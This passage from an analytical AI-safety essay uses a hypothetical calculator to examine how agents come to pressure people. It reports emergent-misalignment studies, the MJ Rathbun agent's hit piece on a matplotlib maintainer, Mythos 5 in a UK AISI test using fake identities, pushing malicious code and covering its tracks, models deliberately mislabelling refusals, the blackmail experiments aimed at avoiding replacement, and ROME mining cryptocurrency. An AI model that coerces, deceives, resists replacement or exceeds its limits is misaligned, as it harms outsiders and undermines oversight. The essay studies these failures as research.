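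Some of the evidence may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but that this effect depended largely on differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them properly against one another. Soligo and colleagues also report that experts in a survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Theory alone is therefore a weak reason to expect that correct arithmetic is safe, and direct tests matter more.

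### Training on correct arithmetic

Most of these studies trained comparison models on good data. Their results are the best available evidence on an honestly scored calculator.

| Training of the comparison models | Change on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers in eight subjects, including maths (Wang and colleagues) | No misalignment |
| Ordinary number sequences (Betley and colleagues) | Zero or almost zero misalignment |
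| Good answers to the same prompts as the bad data, in eight models (Domingues and colleagues) | Almost none |
| Coding tasks with the loopholes closed (Jose and Stastny) | Misalignment stayed low |
| Coding tasks with the cheats disabled (Golechha and colleagues) | A slight drift towards misalignment in one model |

The maths result is the most direct, since the model was trained on 6,000 correct answers and given the same test that detected misalignment after training on wrong ones. Training on good data can also reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a model on correct health advice after insecure code had made it misaligned, and its misalignment fell to 0.5% after 35 training steps. *An Emergent Mirage* gives reason for caution about how complete such reversals are.

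Real answer keys contain mistakes, but a few are unlikely to matter much. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. They detected none with 5% bad data, although the main persona feature was already more active. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found a marked improvement once at least half of the data was correct, but models usually needed 90% or more correct data to approach the original model's safety. Neither study measured these thresholds for arithmetic.

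Training on mistakes that people make naturally may also do less harm than training on deliberate ones. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 5,039 poor human answers to maths questions and, separately, on 3,516 good ones. Some models trained on human data gave misaligned replies, but these came with garbled text and also appeared after training on good data. After the researchers excluded the models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every human dataset.

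Training on correct arithmetic can still weaken a model's safety in another way. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school maths problems made two models substantially less likely to refuse harmful requests. Helping a user do harm is different from threatening the user, but the result shows that harmless training can have unwanted side effects. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found much less damage when a model trained on its own answers instead of new text. A calculator company could therefore have the model solve the sums and train it only on solutions that a checking program accepts.

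None of these studies tested whether a model trained on arithmetic would pressure its users into sending easier sums. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, but not coercion. The definition Wang and colleagues used includes an intent to control people, but their 44 questions were not conversations with people using a calculator.

Small test samples can also miss rare behaviour. If a tester reads 3,000 replies and finds no threats, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an app that gives a million replies a day would produce about 1,000 threats a day.

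Rare threats would matter more if the company later used reinforcement learning over users' whole histories. Suppose the calculator answers 10,000 hard sums in each round of training. At a rate of one in a million, a threat would appear about once in 100 rounds, too rarely for the model to learn much from it. If earlier training on wrong answers or cheating had raised the rate to one in a thousand as a side effect, each round would contain about ten threats. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen any that made users switch to easier sums, because the switch would raise the calculator's score.

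The company can remove most of the model's ability to influence users by limiting its output to digits. A tutor that explains its answers needs words, so its makers have to rely on correct data, a checker without loopholes and specific tests for pressure on users.

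## Agents that pressured people to finish a task

An AI agent can put pressure on many more people than a tutor that explains its answers, which can pressure only the student who is typing. An agent can search the web, publish pages and write to strangers, and it may keep working for days. In 2026, two agents used these abilities against software maintainers who were keeping them from finishing a task. One attacked the character of a maintainer who had rejected its code, and the other invented several people to press a maintainer into approving its code.

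Each agent would have got further with its task if someone had behaved differently, and that kind of payoff is what makes the calculator worrying. It is much less clear that training taught either agent to pressure people.

### Learned, planned or prompted pressure

If an agent badgers a simulated colleague into approving its work and then earns a reward at the end of the task, reinforcement learning strengthens the badgering along with everything else that led to the reward. An agent can learn to pressure people this way only if its training tasks include people, real or simulated, who sometimes give in.

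An agent can also work out during a task that pressure would help. It has already learned from pretraining that people dislike bad publicity and tend to follow a crowd, so further training only has to make it persistent. Suppose an agent solves 80% of its training tasks at the first attempt. If it looks for another way whenever it gets stuck, and finds one in 40% of those cases, its success rate rises to 88%, so training favours looking for another way. Even if every obstacle in training was a bug or a missing file, an agent that meets a person who says no in real use may try to pressure that person.

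The prompt can also suggest pressure, for instance by giving the agent a combative character or by setting a scene in which a threat is the obvious next move. These origins can combine, and a single transcript rarely separates them. Other evidence can:

| Origin | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded pressure | Training records show that pressure earned reward and became more common as training went on |
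| The agent worked it out during the task | The pressure stops when it would no longer help, although the rest of the situation is the same |
| The prompt suggested it | The pressure stops or weakens when someone removes particular wording |

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues varied the payoff in this way, though nobody in their experiment was pressured. They asked models to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that the opposite label would have that consequence, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. The transcripts were identical, so the model was responding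 to the label's stated consequence. Training may still have given it the values it was protecting, since "planned" describes only how a model arrives at an action.

If training rewarded pressure, the developers can change the reward. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point, pressure gets the task done 5% of the time, and the overseers notice half of all attempts. A penalty of more than 0.1 points for each attempt they notice then makes pressure lower the agent's average reward. If an agent first works out how to pressure people when it is in use, training has never penalized that behavior, so the developers have to rely on more general training or on limits to what the agent can do.

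### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a plotting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library. The change responded to a request labelled "Good first issue", which described a possible minor gain in performance (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the submission because the project was receiving many poor contributions from AI tools, and its policy required each contribution to involve a human who could show that they understood the new code.

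The agent answered with a blog post about Shambaugh and linked to it from the closed request. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), on his blog The Shamblog, that the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal information. Its post accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented made-up details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

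Shambaugh describes the agent's attack as an attempt to bully its way into widely used software, and Lynch and colleagues also call it coercion. It doesn't fully fit Nozick's analysis, because the attack came after the refusal and Shambaugh mentions no earlier threat. It was closer to a punishment, like the calculator that gives wrong answers to easy sums after a user sends a hard one. A punishment can still affect later decisions, including those of other maintainers who read about it.

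The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published their account in a follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator said they had set up the agent as a kind of social experiment and denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it appeared. But they had given it a good deal that made the attack possible:

| What the operator provided | How it contributed |
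|---|---|
| A task: find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes | The agent made progress when maintainers accepted its code |
| A website and an instruction to blog often | The agent could publish without anyone's approval |
| Short messages such as "respond how you want" | The agent decided how to answer critics |
| A character file that included "Don't stand down" and called the agent a programming "God" | A combative reply fitted the role |

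The rules in the same file barred the agent from being unpleasant or leaking private information but left everything else "fair game". After the agent reported that people had reacted badly to its post, the operator told it to act more professionally. The agent later published an apology. The operator kept it running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The code, the attack and the apology all appeared within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the posts came too quickly for a person to have researched them by hand, which suggests that the agent acted on its own. But the operator is anonymous, their account can't be checked, and no logs are available beyond the agent's public activity. One reader of the blog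 suspected that a human was role-playing through the agent, because the attack's tone was so different from that of its earlier posts.

If the operator's account is true, the prompt probably explains part of the behaviour. Shambaugh finds the prompt remarkable because it contained no order to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round safety training. The agent could rewrite its own character file, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared, so the agent may have written part of its own prompt.

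The public record contains almost nothing about training. The operator switched between models from several companies, and Shambaugh's account doesn't identify which one wrote the attack. But anyone with access to those models could give them the same task and the same refusal, once with the published character file and once without its combative lines. The file would be the main cause if removing those lines stopped the attacks, and the models' own tendencies would matter more if it didn't.

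### Invented supporters in a government test

The July case is better documented because it happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The institute asked seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the task in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations.

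| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 left the simulated network and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

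A crowd of apparent supporters puts social pressure on a maintainer, but this is more manipulation than coercion. It works mainly by deception, since the maintainer would ignore the comments if they knew one program had written them all. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the tactic "a severe form of dishonesty".

UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to find out how much the models could do. Ordinary users don't get the models in this form. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that the challenge could be solved only by exceeding the agent's limits. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make such behaviour more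 likely, but some agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

The rate of nine runs in 43, or 21%, is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do such things, because the nine runs were not independent decisions. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

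Nobody told the model to deceive anyone, and UK AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The prompt still had some influence, because it gave the model the role of an attacker, and human attackers routinely trick people. The institute could not tell from the transcripts whether training had ever rewarded anything similar. It was also unsure when the model took its surroundings to be real, and two further investigations focused mainly on this question.

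### Did the model think the maintainer was real?

On 23 October UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it.

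In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for UK AISI. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue from there in a simulation, where its actions could not affect anyone. In separate conversations, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the task's limits and whether it would harm a real person.

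After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and harmful. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run observed, even with 16 additions. After the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true attack rate with this instruction could be from about 4% to 30%.

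Five of the other six models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". A lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern, because random mistakes would have supported both conclusions, and weaker Anthropic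 models made fewer of these invalid arguments.

This makes an innocent misunderstanding unlikely as the whole explanation. A strong learned tendency to complete tasks, with the reasoning bent to suit it, fits better than careful planning in which the model weighs the harm and decides that the task is worth it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect something similar, but they had no access to training information and call their evidence indirect.

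Anthropic is better placed to check, because it could search the training tasks for simulated people who gave in to fake endorsements and test earlier versions of Mythos 5 to see when the behaviour appeared. If the tasks contained no such people but the behaviour still increased with training on hard technical problems, general persistence would be the more likely cause.

Anthropic had already reported that, in its own tests, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that the model recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them.

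### Newer models in the same kind of test

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and looked at the reasons the models gave when they stopped before doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for stopping short |
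|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

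These figures measure attacks on software, so they are only a rough guide to how often a model would pressure a person. The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never got as far as delivering malicious code, mostly because obstacles stopped it, and it might go further where they are smaller.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities in the simulations. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. It might act differently towards people it believed were real, but the attacks went beyond its instructions either way.

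The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The newer models could be better trained, or they could be more aware of being tested. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered while working on the challenges that it might be in a test of its alignment, and the newer models considered this much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects such a test could behave worse in ordinary work, and testing it in a simulation it recognises can't rule this out.

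### Blackmail in a fictional company

Neither of the 2026 agents is known to have made an explicit threat, but language models did so in experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. In the best-known scenario, a model managed the email of a fictional company. It learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Many models wrote to the executive and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. This is coercion in Nozick's sense, with a stated demand and consequence.

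Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The prompts did not ask for blackmail, and the models' written reasoning often set out why it would work. In the main version, the model's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction. When the researchers removed this conflict, the threat of replacement alone could still lead to blackmail. Blackmail almost disappeared when they removed that threat too. The models were therefore responding to what they stood to gain, which is good evidence that they worked out the blackmail from the situation. This evidence doesn't show why they acted to prevent their replacement. One argument is that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep control of its situation, but a model could also have learned this behavior from stories about machines that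 resist being switched off.

The main criticism is that the setting was contrived. Shambaugh notes that Anthropic itself called such scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. Within a handful of emails, the model had a secret, a deadline and few other ways to save itself. A human reader would also guess what was supposed to happen next. On this view, the prompt suggested blackmail without mentioning it, and the high blackmail rates show how models continue a certain kind of story.

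The researchers had some evidence that Claude Opus 4 wasn't merely playing along with a test. It used blackmail in 55% of runs when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. A model that was playing along should have shown the opposite pattern. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and what a model writes about its beliefs may not drive its behaviour, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

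The criticism casts more doubt on the measured rates of coercion than on the models' ability to coerce. The experiments showed that models could find leverage, connect it to a demand and write a threat without being trained on the scenario. They provide almost no information about how often an agent would do this in an ordinary office, where secrets and deadlines rarely coincide.

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, according to Lynch and colleagues. Good results on these well-known tests are weaker evidence than they would have been in 2025, because newer models may recognise the scenario. In 2026 Lynch and colleagues searched for other failures by inventing new situations and adjusting them until models misbehaved. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. The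 user wanted the blackmail, so the simplest explanation is that the model was following the request.

### Computing power diverted during training

A calculator network might benefit from more computing power as well as easier sums. An agent called ROME took computing power during its training, though it didn't pressure anyone to get it, as its developers describe in *Let It Flow* (2025).

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it was typical of cryptocurrency mining, and some came from attempts to reach internal parts of the network. The developers at first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the alerts recurred over several training runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code. They found from the logs that the agent had, on its own initiative, diverted processors to mining and, in another instance, opened a remote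 connection to an outside computer.

The developers say that neither the prompts nor the tasks called for these actions, which they describe as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that the mining served some further goal, but they don't identify one. The mining also took processors away from training. ROME is therefore evidence that an agent can misuse computing power without being told to, but not that it will gather computing power to do its task better.

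The developers' account does not show whether reward encouraged the mining. They could test this by comparing the rewards for episodes with and without mining, and by checking whether mining became more common during training. They report that the alerts came intermittently and with no clear pattern over time, which is slight evidence against training having steadily strengthened the behaviour. The agent may have reproduced commands it had seen in text about running servers, which would require neither a plan nor a reward.

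### What a calculator lacks

All these agents could do far more than return an answer. The calculator network has almost none of the abilities that the cases depended on:

| What the agents had | What it made possible | The calculator network |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Accusations, invented endorsements and threats | One number per sum |
| Accounts | Joining public discussions, even as several people at once | None |
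| Tools | Finding personal details, publishing posts, sending messages, running code | None |
| Memory | Carrying a refusal and facts about a person into later steps | None, if it handles each sum afresh |
| Long tasks | Trying something else after a refusal | One step per sum |

A company could add all of these through ordinary product decisions. Suppose it builds a maths tutor on a language model, gives it a record of each student's progress and connects it to email so that it can send reminders. The company then gives the tutor a long task, such as raising a class's average mark by the end of term. The tutor could email the parents of the weakest students and falsely warn that a poor mark will ruin their child's chances unless the child drops the course. The average would rise as those students left. The tutor could do this even if training had never rewarded such an email, because it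 could predict the effect from what it had learned about parents.

In both 2026 cases the pressure ultimately failed to get the code accepted because a human reviewer made the final decision. UK AISI warns that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that UK AISI has since limited what its agents can reach on the internet and begun monitoring tests as they run. A calculator company has an easier job, since a tutor can teach arithmetic without its own accounts or the ability to message strangers. If the tutor needs to contact parents, a teacher can read each message before it goes out.
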